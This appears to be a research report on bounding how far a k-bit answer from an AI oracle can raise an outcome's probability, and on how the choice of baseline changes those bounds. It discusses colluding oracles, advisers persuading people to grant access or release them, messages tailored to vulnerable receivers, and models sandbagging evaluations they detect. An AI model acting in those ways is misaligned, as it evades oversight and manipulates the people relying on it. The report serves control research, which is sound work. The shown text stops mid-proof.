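# Choosing the baseline in bounds on how far a k-bit AI answer can steer an outcome

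## What a bit-counting bound says and why it needs a baseline

Some proposals for using a powerful AI system safely restrict it to answering questions and limit the length of its answers. AI safety writers call such a question-answering system an oracle. Its answers can still do harm because people act on them. An answer might lead its reader to a bad purchase or a bad policy, or persuade the reader to give the system more access. Shorter answers leave less room for this, and a simple counting argument quantifies the difference. An answer of k bits is one of 2^k possible messages, and by this argument it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2^k. The limit is a factor of two for one bit, eight for three bits, and 1,024 for ten bits.

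A bit-counting bound limits a ratio to at most 2^k. The ratio is the probability of the outcome once the AI has answered, divided by its probability in a comparison situation, the baseline. The bound is meaningless until the baseline is specified. It could be a randomly chosen answer, no answer at all, the best decision the reader could have made alone, an honest answer, or the answer a human expert would usually give. The choice of baseline can change the ratio a hundredfold, and the 2^k limit fails for some of these baselines.

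The best-known design of this type uses no probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that can only choose from a list of allowed answers, at the extreme just yes or no. The designers make sure that no answer on the list could lead to the system escaping human control. If they want general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Safety then depends on someone knowing that every allowed answer is harmless. The counting argument is for cases where nobody knows this. It limits how much even the worst allowed answer can do, relative to a baseline.

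### Terms

The *adviser* is the AI system that sends the answer, and the *receiver* is the person or institution that reads it and acts. The *target outcome*, E, is the event whose probability the adviser might raise. E can be any event a safety analyst is worried about, whether or not the adviser wants it.

The *response rule*, r(m), is the probability of E if the receiver gets message m as the adviser's answer. It covers everything between the arrival of the message and the outcome: how much the receiver trusts the adviser, what checks the receiver makes, what other people do, and luck.

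The *baseline* is the situation, or the distribution over messages, that we compare with the adviser's actual answer. The *baseline risk* is the probability of E under the baseline. The *steering factor* is the probability of E given the adviser's answer, divided by the baseline risk. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of *bits of steering*, so a steering factor of 8 is 3 bits.

This report uses one example throughout. A purchasing office (the receiver) asks an AI system (the adviser) which of eight suppliers should get a contract. Naming one of eight suppliers takes three bits, so k = 3. The target outcome is that one supplier, H, gets the contract. H gets it with probability 0.8 if the adviser names H, and with probability 0.02 if the adviser names any other supplier. In this example, the adviser names H.

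### The basic bound

Take any message m. The values of the response rule are probabilities, so none of them is negative, and r(m) cannot exceed the sum of r over all the messages:

r(m) ≤ sum of r over all 2^k messages

= 2^k × (average of r over all 2^k messages).

The average in the second line is the probability of E if the receiver gets a message picked uniformly at random. So the adviser's answer makes E at most 2^k times as likely as a random message would. For the suppliers, the average is (0.8 + 7 × 0.02)/8 = 0.1175. Eight times that is 0.94, which is above the true probability of 0.8.

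The proof assumes nothing about the adviser, who may be malicious and know the receiver's weaknesses in detail. The adviser may also randomise, since a mixture of messages cannot do better than the best message in it. The proof doesn't assume that the receiver is sensible either. A gullible receiver has a high r for some messages, but those same values raise the average. If one message in eight is certain to bring about a disaster, a random message brings it about at least one time in eight.

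The steering factor equals 2^k only when every other message has r = 0, as with a lock that opens to a single code. If the receiver ignores the answer, r is the same for all messages and the steering factor is 1. Most real cases will fall between these two, so 2^k is an upper bound that usually exceeds the actual steering factor.

The ceiling is also useful only when the random-message risk is small. With three bits and a random-message risk of 0.2, the ceiling is 1.6, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For a 20-bit answer, the random-message risk must be below about one in a million for the ceiling to rule anything out.

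The bound holds only if k counts everything the adviser sends that bears on E. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the remaining 5. The two oracles might collude, each sending a half that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination, unless the designers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. The counting limit is 32 for each half and 1,024 for the two together.

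The second condition is that the response rule is the same on both sides of the comparison. Repeated use can break this condition because it changes how much a person relies on the advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows the advice with probability ε each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After a message that builds reliance with strength η, ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is the rate at which reliance fades. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser earns approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more. Building reliance slightly lowers approval at first but raises it later. The adviser's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen.

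The counting bound holds in each round for the response rule used in that round, so a random-message risk measured in round one is the wrong baseline for round sixteen. Treating the whole session as one long message avoids this problem, but sixteen 3-bit answers make 48 bits, and the resulting limit, a factor of about 280 trillion, is correct but too loose to be of much use.

### An adviser that sees the case

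So far the adviser has had no information about the case. In practice, people consult an adviser because it has some, such as the bids, the firms' records, and perhaps who will read the answer. Let x be the case and r(m, x) the probability of E if message m arrives in case x. The adviser can now choose a different message for each x.

The two-line argument applies to each case x separately. Whatever message the adviser sends, the probability of E is at most 2^k times the average of r(m, x) over all messages m. We can then average both sides over the cases, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the adviser's overall probability of bringing about E, and the right side becomes 2^k times the probability of E when the receiver gets a random message chosen independently of the case. The factor is still 2^k, so letting the adviser see the case does not raise the bound.

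Knowing more about the environment does help the adviser reach the bound. Wentworth's *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* describes a toy environment with one hidden bit and a one-bit action, where the outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Let E be the outcome 0. An adviser that cannot see the hidden bit gets E half the time whatever it sends, as a random message would, so its steering factor is 1. If the adviser can see the bit, it gets E every time, and its steering factor is 2, the most the bound allows for one bit.

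Wentworth asked whether observing N bits can add at most N bits of optimization, and the answer turned out to be no. The counterexample is a channel for million-bit messages that is locked with a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, and a sender who knows it gets about a million bits through. This doesn't contradict the counting bound, because the two results concern different quantities. Wentworth measures how much one could learn about a randomly assigned goal by looking at the outcome, whereas the steering factor concerns one fixed target. The counting bound also includes the password, since the sender has to transmit it along with the message. A random transmission delivers any particular message with probability 2^−1,000,050 and an informed sender delivers it with certainty, so the ratio is 2^1,000,050, exactly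 the maximum the bound allows for 1,000,050 bits.

### The general form

Nothing in the argument forces the baseline to be a uniformly random message. Let P(m) be the probability that the adviser sends m, and let Q(m) be the probability that the receiver gets m under some baseline. Then

probability of E under the adviser = sum of P(m) × r(m)

= sum of (P(m)/Q(m)) × Q(m) × r(m)

≤ W × (sum of Q(m) × r(m)),

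where W is the largest value of P(m)/Q(m) over all messages. The last sum is the baseline risk. W is the *worst-case ratio*, and it takes over the role that 2^k played before: the steering factor is at most W. If the adviser sees the case, the same steps go through with both probabilities conditional on the case, and W is then the largest ratio over all messages and cases.

This is an instance of a standard result in information theory. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey a family of measures of how far one probability distribution is from another. The largest member is the logarithm of W, and KL divergence, the average of the same log ratio over the adviser's messages, is a smaller one. They prove that W is also the largest ratio P(A)/Q(A) for any set of messages A, so grouping messages never gives a larger ratio than the worst single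 message. They also prove the data processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same random process never increases the divergence between them. A receiver with a fixed response rule is such a process, taking in messages and producing E or not-E.

If the baseline is uniform, every Q(m) is 1/2^k. No P(m) is greater than 1, so W is at most 2^k, which gives the basic bound.

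No other baseline over the same messages gives this guarantee against every adviser. If Q is not uniform, it must give some message a probability below 1/2^k, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. An adviser that always sends this message has a worst-case ratio above 2^k. If E happens exactly when that message arrives, the steering factor equals the ratio. When the baseline gives the message zero probability, W is infinite by the usual convention and puts no limit on the steering factor.

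A particular adviser can stay within a factor of 2^k of a non-uniform baseline if it never favours any message much more than the baseline does. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution ranked by a stated goal, has a limit of this type, 1/q, by construction. But such a limit comes from how the adviser chooses its answers, so counting the bits in them would not reveal it.

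The general form assumes that the baseline is a distribution over messages. Silence is usually not one of the 2^k messages, so the inequality does not cover a comparison with giving no answer unless one adds something to the set-up.

### Yudkowsky's bits of optimization

An older use of bits in this field also depends on a baseline. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the power of a mind, or of any process that works like one, by how small a target it hits. The power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of the outcome space that is at least as good as the actual outcome, judged by the process's preferences. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a roughly one-in-a-million target.

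A share of outcomes depends on how the outcomes are weighted. Yudkowsky says in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that the improbability is "relative to some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes this measure in its definition as a default distribution, which we can read as our beliefs about the outcome if we do nothing or take some default action. Achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is one in four.

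Let E be the event "an outcome at least this good". If a process achieves E with certainty, its bits of steering against the default distribution equal its bits of optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. The target for the steering factor is fixed in advance, whereas the target in Yudkowsky's measure is defined by the result.

Yudkowsky also noticed that people switch baselines without meaning to. When judging how impressive a solution is, they usually compare it with what a person would find obvious rather than with random noise, so a solution that is astronomically unlikely by chance can score close to zero. A commenter on the 2023 post called finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". That seems too strong for advice, where some baselines, such as a random message, are easy to state exactly. But a random message may not be the comparison people care about.

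### The supplier example under four baselines

In the supplier example, the adviser names H, and H gets the contract with probability 0.8, which stays fixed in what follows. We need two more facts to compute steering factors. If the office gets no answer, H wins the contract with probability 0.001. A human adviser in the same position would name H 2% of the time. An honest answer in this example names some other firm.

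| Baseline | Where the baseline risk comes from | Baseline risk | Steering factor | Bits of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random message | (0.8 + 7 × 0.02)/8 | 0.1175 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| No answer | given | 0.001 | 800 | 9.6 |
| Honest answer | another firm named | 0.02 | 40 | 5.3 |
| Human adviser | 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.02 | 0.0356 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

The table has no row for the best decision the office could have made without the adviser's information, because the example does not specify what the office knows.

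A 3-bit answer can make an outcome at most 8 times as likely, which is 3 bits of steering, but this limit holds only when the effect is measured against the random-message baseline. The same answer, with the same effect on the same office, counts as 2.8 bits of steering against that baseline and 9.6 bits against another.

Much of this spread comes from dividing by small numbers. Oberman avoids division and measures an adviser's power by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any event with the adviser and its probability without. Subtracting each baseline risk in the table from 0.8 gives four results between 0.68 and 0.80, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. But when both probabilities are tiny, the difference is tiny too, even if the ratio is large. An answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million has a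 steering factor of 1,000, but the difference is less than one in a million.

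## A random message as the baseline

The basic bound compares the adviser's answer with a message picked uniformly at random. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a set-up in which the random message could actually be sent. An AI switches on when a signal passes through a wire, but there is a tiny chance that something blocks the signal. If the AI stays off, a stand-in system sends a random message instead. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks and the stand-in picks one at random, so the stand-in finds the best performer one time in a thousand. An AI that always found it would have a steering factor of 1,000, the most that a choice among a thousand messages (just under 10 bits) allows. The paper calls this AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway.

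### Holding the response rule fixed

The response rule r(m) describes how the receiver reacts to a message that arrives as the adviser's answer, so the receiver must react to the random message exactly as if the adviser had chosen it. Armstrong and Levinstein design for this by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. A receiver who knew the message was random would probably ignore it, which would change the baseline risk. In the supplier example, the baseline risk would fall to the risk with no answer, and the steering factor of 800 would be far above the limit of 8.

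The stated source of a message can account for nearly all of its effect. In an experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody who worked unaided chose person C, but 35% of those who heard that an AI had identified C did, and they explained that they trusted the AI or thought it could not be wrong. Had they heard that someone drew the letter C from a hat, they would have had no reason to choose C, and the baseline risk would have been close to zero. If the baseline risk is zero, no finite factor can bound the ratio of the risk with the AI's message to the baseline risk.

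Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran an experiment that meets the condition. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants judged from memory whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they chose again. They did not know the feedback was random. They reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed.

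If E is a reversal, these two figures are a measured response rule for a one-bit message. Their average, the random-message risk, is about 29.8%. The counting bound is twice that, so no adviser limited to agreeing or disagreeing could have produced reversals in more than about 59.5% of cases, even if it knew which participants were easiest to sway. Disagreeing every time would have produced reversals in 58.3% of cases, close to the bound. But a robot that never agreed might soon have lost credibility, and then the measured rates would no longer apply.

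Random messages can lose their credibility in the same way. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had volunteers guess over ten trials whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. Some were given random suggestions said to come from an AI, and others were given random suggestions said to come from earlier participants. People followed the suggestions more often when they were attributed to an AI. Over that many trials, a participant could notice that the suggestions were arbitrary and begin to trust them less. If receivers trust the test messages less than they will trust the real adviser, the test underestimates the baseline risk and the ceiling computed from it is dangerously low.

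The condition still holds if the receiver can tell from a single message that it is nonsense, because r(m) already includes the reaction to the content of m. It fails when the receiver learns something from outside the message, such as from a different label or a run of odd messages before it.

When advice is low-stakes, people can respond to a message in nearly the same way whether it was picked at random or chosen for them. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used ten days of data from the Yahoo! front page, where some visitors saw a featured article picked at random from the roughly 20 available at the time. From about 40 million of these recorded events, they estimated how often people would click if the site always showed its own recommended article. The estimates came very close to the click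 rates among visitors who did get the recommendations.

Visitors who got the recommendations saw the same winning article repeatedly, while visitors in the random group mostly saw different articles. People probably click less on an article they have already seen, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of the same article as one.

### The ceiling is a sum of risks

As in the proof of the basic bound, 2^k times the average risk is the sum of the risks of all the possible answers. The adviser's probability of bringing about E is at most this sum, so the bound is informative only if the sum is below 1. The sum is at least 1 if any single message is certain to bring about E.

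A committee asks an adviser whether to give an AI system access to the internet, and it follows the answer. Let E be the event that the system gets access, so "yes" causes E and "no" prevents it. A random answer causes E with probability 0.5, so the ceiling on E's probability is 2 × 0.5 = 1. An adviser that answers "yes" reaches this ceiling. It has complete control of the decision, but its steering factor is only 2, or one bit.

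No better argument could lower the upper bound in this case, because an adviser we assume nothing about may simply answer "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either answer from a yes/no oracle would lead to the oracle's release. This is plausible if the question is about the weather, but false if the question is whether to release the oracle.

Suppose a customer asks which of two products to buy, and each product harms one buyer in a billion. The answer is still one bit and the factor is still 2, but the risks sum to two in a billion. The ceiling is 500 million times lower than in the approval case, entirely because the response rule is different.

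The ceiling is two in a billion, even though neither product's risk is above one in a billion, because an adviser can match its message to the customer. Suppose one product harms only people with a certain rare allergy and the other harms only people with a different one. An adviser that knows each customer's allergies can direct customers with either allergy to the product that will harm them, so two customers in a billion come to harm. An adviser that knows nothing about the customer can't exceed one in a billion.

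Longer answers leave more room for this. Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers, each of which brings about E in 0.1% of cases. An adviser that can't see the case causes E 0.1% of the time, whatever it sends. But if a thousand of the answers are dangerous in different cases, together they cover every case, and an adviser that sees the case can bring about E every time. The risks sum to 1.024, so the counting bound correctly gives no protection. Checking each answer on typical cases and finding it acceptable would give a false sense of security.

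Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst whose next step depends on the output of an earlier step. For any output fixed in advance, the next step gives a misleading result on at most a fraction β of the datasets that might have been drawn. However, the actual output came from the dataset itself, so it may be one that makes the next step misleading on that dataset, even if nobody is malicious. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove that if the earlier output is k bits long, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2^k × β, by adding up the risks over all possible outputs. The dataset corresponds to our case x, the earlier step to the adviser, and the next step to the receiver.

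One application is a procedure that lets an analyst check many results against the same reserved data, as long as the answers can be described concisely. The factor 2^k is often tolerable in statistics because β can fall exponentially as the dataset grows, so each extra bit requires only a modest amount of extra data. It's hard to see a comparable way to reduce a human receiver's risks.

### The cost of certifying a risk by testing

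If nobody knows the risks of the individual messages, one could try to estimate the average by sending random messages and counting how often E happens. Even if E never happens, the average risk may still be above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons who reported zero complications. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds for n above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists also use it, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

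The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial has probability p of producing the event, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the event would therefore occur at least once in n trials at least 95% of the time.

Suppose we want to certify that an adviser with 10-bit answers brings about E with probability at most 1%. The random-message risk must be at most 0.01/1,024, or one in 102,400. By the rule of three, this takes 3 × 102,400 = 307,200 trials without a single event. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

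| Length of answer | Highest random-message risk allowed | Event-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 3 bits | 1 in 800 | 2,400 |
| 8 bits | 1 in 25,600 | 76,800 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 102,400 | 307,200 |
| 20 bits | 1 in 105 million | 315 million |

The figure for 10 bits equals 300 trials on each of the 1,024 messages. If just one message is dangerous, only the trials that happen to use it can reveal the danger, and on average that is one trial in 1,024. Li and colleagues have the same problem when they use random data to evaluate a recommender. With K articles, a random choice matches the recommender's choice one time in K, so they expect to need K recorded events for each one they can use.

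Testing at this scale would be unusual. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight suites of test questions for AI models, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. That many trials would be enough for a 2-bit answer but slightly too few for a 3-bit one. Kaur's illustrative feasibility limit of 100,000 trials would allow answers of up to 8 bits.

Testing the adviser itself takes far less effort. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% risk at the same level of confidence. But that result carries over only if the adviser behaves in use as it did in the test, and Kaur points out that models can strategically underperform in evaluations they detect. More generally, a clean test on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the risk under another without an assumption linking the two, because harmful inputs may be almost absent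 from the test and very common in use.

Testing messages chosen uniformly at random limits how far the adviser's choice of message can depart from the test. Every message has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up in each trial, so the adviser can't be more than 1,024 times as likely to send any message as the test was. The test needs 1,024 times as many trials to allow for any choice of message by the adviser. Uniform testing doesn't limit how far the adviser's cases can differ from the test cases. If the test uses routine purchases and the adviser later handles emergency ones, the test result may not apply.

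The 2^k limit does not hold if the baseline replays the adviser's own past answers, shuffled so that each goes to the wrong case. Suppose a one-bit adviser sends one of its two messages in only 1% of cases, exactly those where that message is certain to cause E. The message does nothing in other cases, and the other message is always harmless. The adviser's risk is 1%. After shuffling, the dangerous message is still sent 1% of the time, but it reaches a vulnerable case in only 1% of those instances, so the measured risk is one in 10,000. The ratio of the two risks is 100, while the limit for one bit is 2. Uniformly random messages would have given a measured risk of 0.5% and a ratio of 2.

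Dwork and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee that covers shuffled answers. If b is the risk after shuffling, the true risk is at most 2√(2^k × b). For our 10-bit example, b would have to be below about one in 41 million, and certifying that would take roughly 123 million event-free trials, 400 times as many as with uniform messages.

All these numbers assume independent trials. If the same person receives several test messages, the results will be correlated, and each will provide less information. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, ten trials per group with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective number of trials by a factor of 1.9. With ten messages per person, the number of trials needed would therefore rise from 307,200 to about 584,000, spread over about 58,000 people. This is a rough approximation, and using fewer people would make the problem worse, partly because each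 person would have more chances to notice that the advice was arbitrary.

E must also be able to occur in the trials. If the random-message risk were exactly at the permitted limit, 307,200 trials would produce E three times on average. That is tolerable when E is a bad purchase in a simulation, but not when E is a real catastrophe. For a catastrophe, a tester would have to count an earlier step, such as the receiver's decision to go ahead, and argue separately for how often that step leads to E.

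### The case for and against this baseline

The main advantage of the random-message baseline is that it needs no model of the adviser's motives or ability. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. The counting bound is equally general, and it can be tested without the adviser. Someone with the list of messages and a group of receivers could run the trials before the AI exists, so the AI couldn't manipulate the result.

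In principle, the certificate would still hold if a much more capable adviser replaced the current one, but this again depends on the response rule staying the same. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way when it disagreed. People may well trust a more capable adviser more, and the old measurements would then be out of date even though the list of messages had not changed.

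The main objection to this baseline is that nobody would otherwise act on random advice. A purchasing office without an AI does not choose suppliers at random, so a ratio to the outcome of random choice is of little practical interest. Random advice also does harm when people believe it. In the drone experiment, participants were right 72.1% of the time at first, but only 53.8% of the time after the robot had disagreed with them. An adviser could do better than this baseline and still leave its users worse off than if they had never consulted it.

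The random message can be defended as a device for calculating a ceiling on the actual probability of E, not a serious alternative to the AI's answer. The ceiling holds whatever anyone would have done otherwise. This defense seems right to me about the arithmetic, but it limits what the baseline is good for. As the approval example shows, a small steering factor is not reassuring by itself. All the reassurance has to come from a small sum of risks, which someone has to establish by testing or by knowing the options well.

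Comparison with a random choice is more natural when every option on the list is a serious candidate. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss an oracle that chooses which research project to fund. Because success is hard to judge in isolation, they suggest also funding a random project from the same list and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. A funder could accept the random project because someone has already removed the bad ones. The baseline still depends on which projects are on the list and how often each appears.

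## How the list of possible messages changes the random baseline

"A uniformly random message" is defined only relative to a list of possible messages. The supplier example used a list of eight names. An office that receives its answers as text could instead list every string of characters that fits on the screen, or only the strings that are grammatical English. The average risk differs between these lists, so the same answer to the same office has a different steering factor under each.

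Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, applies the principle to colours. If the options are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible. One reply is to apply the principle only to the finest partition, the list that divides the possibilities as finely as possible. The notes present this as a solution that at first seems to work. A digital channel has a finest partition, the list of all k-bit strings, but the receiver may treat many of those strings alike.

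### Several steering factors for one answer

Suppose the office accepts sixteen messages instead of eight. Nine of them name H in different words, such as "H" and "Choose H", and each of the other seven firms has one message. The office responds only to the firm named, so H gets the contract with probability 0.8 whichever of the nine wordings the office receives. The random-message risk is (9 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.02)/16 = 0.459. If another firm has the nine wordings and H has only one, the risk is (0.8 + 15 × 0.02)/16 = 0.069.

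| List | Messages | Random-message risk | Steering factor | Ceiling on the probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for each firm | 8 | 0.1175 | 6.8 | 0.94 |
| Nine wordings for H | 16 | 0.459 | 1.7 | 7.34 |
| Nine wordings for another firm | 16 | 0.069 | 11.6 | 1.10 |

In every row, the adviser names H and H wins with probability 0.8. By adding wordings for one firm or another, an analyst could get any steering factor between 1 and 40. A vendor who wanted a reassuringly low factor could list many wordings of the dangerous answer.

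The ceiling is harder to abuse because it is a sum of risks, so extra wordings can only raise it. A ceiling of 7.34 is still valid, though too high to be useful.

Meaningless entries distort the steering factor in the other direction. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the extreme case of a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and "a zillion" ways of breaking them, which makes anything that leaves physics alone look like a superb optimizer. Suppose the office uses a 10-bit channel in which eight strings name firms and the other 1,016 mean nothing. If the office treats a meaningless string as no answer, in which case H wins with probability 0.001, the random-message risk is 0.0019 and the steering factor is 419. Adding more meaningless strings moves this baseline closer to the no-answer baseline.

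### Bit strings, texts and recommendations

Most strings of letters are meaningless in this way. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that printed English carries about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 for random letters and spaces. At these rates, about 2^100 of the 2^480 possible 100-character strings are ordinary English texts. Random typing would produce an ordinary English text about once in 10^114 attempts.

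A uniform choice among grammatical texts avoids the gibberish, but almost all of those texts have nothing to do with suppliers. The office would ignore a random paragraph about a wedding, so the baseline risk would again be close to the risk with no answer. The number of texts to count is also unclear. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to measure how many bits it takes to encode the next piece of a text, given what came before. The number kept falling as the models received more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, and it was higher for poetry than for Wikipedia. An estimate of the number of plausible texts therefore depends on the genre and on how much context it uses.

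The third option is to list distinct recommendations. This is probably what most people mean when they say that an answer "chooses one of eight", but someone has to decide which texts make the same recommendation. Researchers who study language models' reliability face the same task. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a model's probability is split between "computer" and "PC" even when they express the same answer, so the right answer can look less probable than it is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and treat variation in the answers as a sign that it is making them up. They group two answers if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In one case their method separated "1998" from "1 October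 1998", though the difference probably didn't matter for the question. They conclude that grouping requires context and judgement.

Automatic tools for comparing answers can rate equivalent answers as different and contradictory answers as similar. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested several on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Tools that judge whether one sentence follows from another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers that differed mainly in length. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

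For a safety bound, merging two wordings that people respond to differently is a much worse error than separating two equivalent ones. Merging can make the ceiling false, while separating adds an unnecessary entry to the list and loosens the ceiling. For example, suppose the adviser writes its own text, and one persuasive paragraph for H wins the contract with probability 0.95. An analyst who tested only the bare name would have calculated a ceiling of 0.94.

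Two texts can safely share an entry only if they lead to E with the same probability in every case, and having the same meaning doesn't guarantee this. A simple precaution is to let the adviser send only a number from 1 to 8 and have a fixed program turn it into a standard sentence, so the adviser has no control over the wording.

### Long answers to small questions

If bits are counted by raw length, the bound sets no useful limit for ordinary prose. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens (words and word-pieces), so each token counts as 16.6 bits. An average token is 4.79 characters long, so a 500-token answer is about a page of text and gives the adviser 8,300 bits.

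Ordinary English is much more predictable than that. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token in 925 stories posted on Reddit, which is 3.7 bits per token, or about 1,850 bits for the page. Even if this were the right count, the ceiling would rule something out only if the random-message risk were below one in 10^556, which is too low for any test to establish.

The lower count isn't safe to use anyway, because it describes how people usually write, and the adviser doesn't have to write that way. A filter could enforce the count by rejecting any text to which a fixed language model assigns a probability below 2^−1,850. At most 2^1,850 texts could pass, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1, but that would still leave the adviser far too many texts to choose from.

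The decision may need only one bit. If a page of advice can affect E only by making a committee approve or reject a proposal, the probability of E is at most the risk after approval plus the risk after rejection, however long the page is. This ceiling is twice the risk when the decision is made by coin flip, so the baseline is now a random decision instead of a random page. If a random page would lead to approval one time in a million and the adviser's page always does, the adviser has made approval a million times as likely as it would be with a random page, but only twice as likely as it would be with a coin flip.

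Counting the decision works only if the text cannot affect E in any other way. A committee that reads the whole page may also trust the adviser more afterward, or pass the page on to someone else. To prevent this, a program could extract the "yes" or "no" and delete the rest before anyone reads it.

### Stored content, timing and format

A short message can have large effects by pointing to something the receiver already has. Suppose the office keeps 1,024 complete purchasing plans on file, and the adviser sends a 10-bit number to pick which one to carry out. One plan is certain to bring about E and the others are harmless. The adviser can make E certain with ten bits, even if the plan runs to thousands of pages.

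The 2^k bound still holds because a random number also selects a plan. It picks the dangerous one with probability 1/1,024, so the bound is 1,024 times that, or 1. An analyst who forgets the files might assume that a random 10-bit number leads to E once in a billion times. The calculated ceiling would then be about one in a million, when the true probability is 1.

If the adviser wrote the plans, they are part of its message and k must include their length. A web link raises a similar problem because whoever controls the page can change it after the trials that measured the baseline risk.

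The count must also include when and how the answer arrives. Suppose the adviser may name a supplier at any second within an hour. It then has 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 possible messages, or 14.8 bits instead of 3. Capital letters, extra spaces, file names and the option of sending nothing add more possible messages. These choices are harmless if nobody and nothing responds to them, but an automated system might act on the arrival time even if the purchasing staff never notice it. Designers can remove most of this freedom by releasing every answer at a fixed time in a fixed format.

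### Weighting messages by length

All the lists so far have had a maximum message length. A uniform distribution over messages of every length is impossible, since infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. One alternative is to give shorter messages higher probabilities.

This requires a prefix-free code, in which no message's string of bits is the beginning of another's. If we flip a fair coin until the results form a complete message, a message of length L comes up with probability 2^−L. No sequence of flips can produce two different messages, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. We can assign any leftover probability to an arbitrary message.

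The general form of the bound, with a baseline probability of 2^−L for a message m of length L, gives

r(m) ≤ 2^L × baseline risk.

Each message now has its own limit. A 3-bit message can make E at most eight times as likely as the baseline does, even if the same code contains million-bit messages.

The choice of code still affects the result. Suppose the office gives its usual supplier a 1-bit code, a second firm a 3-bit code, and H and the other five firms 4-bit codes, so the baseline names H one time in sixteen. The baseline risk is 0.069 and the steering factor is 11.6, the same as when H had one of sixteen wordings. If H had the 1-bit code, the baseline risk would be 0.41 and the steering factor just under 2. Shortening a message's code by one bit has the same effect as doubling its number of wordings on a uniform list.

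Nearly any baseline can be described as length-weighted. As Scheibner and colleagues explain, a language model's probability for a piece of text gives a code length equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. A code built from a model of English gives fluent English short encodings, and feeding random bits into its decoder produces something close to fluent English.

Some theorists use computer programs as the messages, because the choice of programming language then matters less. Switching languages lengthens any program by at most the size of one translator that works for all programs. But a 100-bit translator can still raise the limit on steering by a factor of 2^100.

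### Bounded output and quantilizers

Length weighting is central to an argument that limiting an AI's output has the same effect as using a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution. In a 2021 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, the user itaibn0 compares a quantilizer with an optimizer that always picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits, and claims that, for any goal, each performs as well as the other when q = 2^−n, if the weaker one gets a constant number of extra bits.

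The first direction is that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer:

1. Let s be the best strategy that anyone can describe in at most n bits. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) descriptions of that length, so s makes up more than 2^−(n+1) of them.
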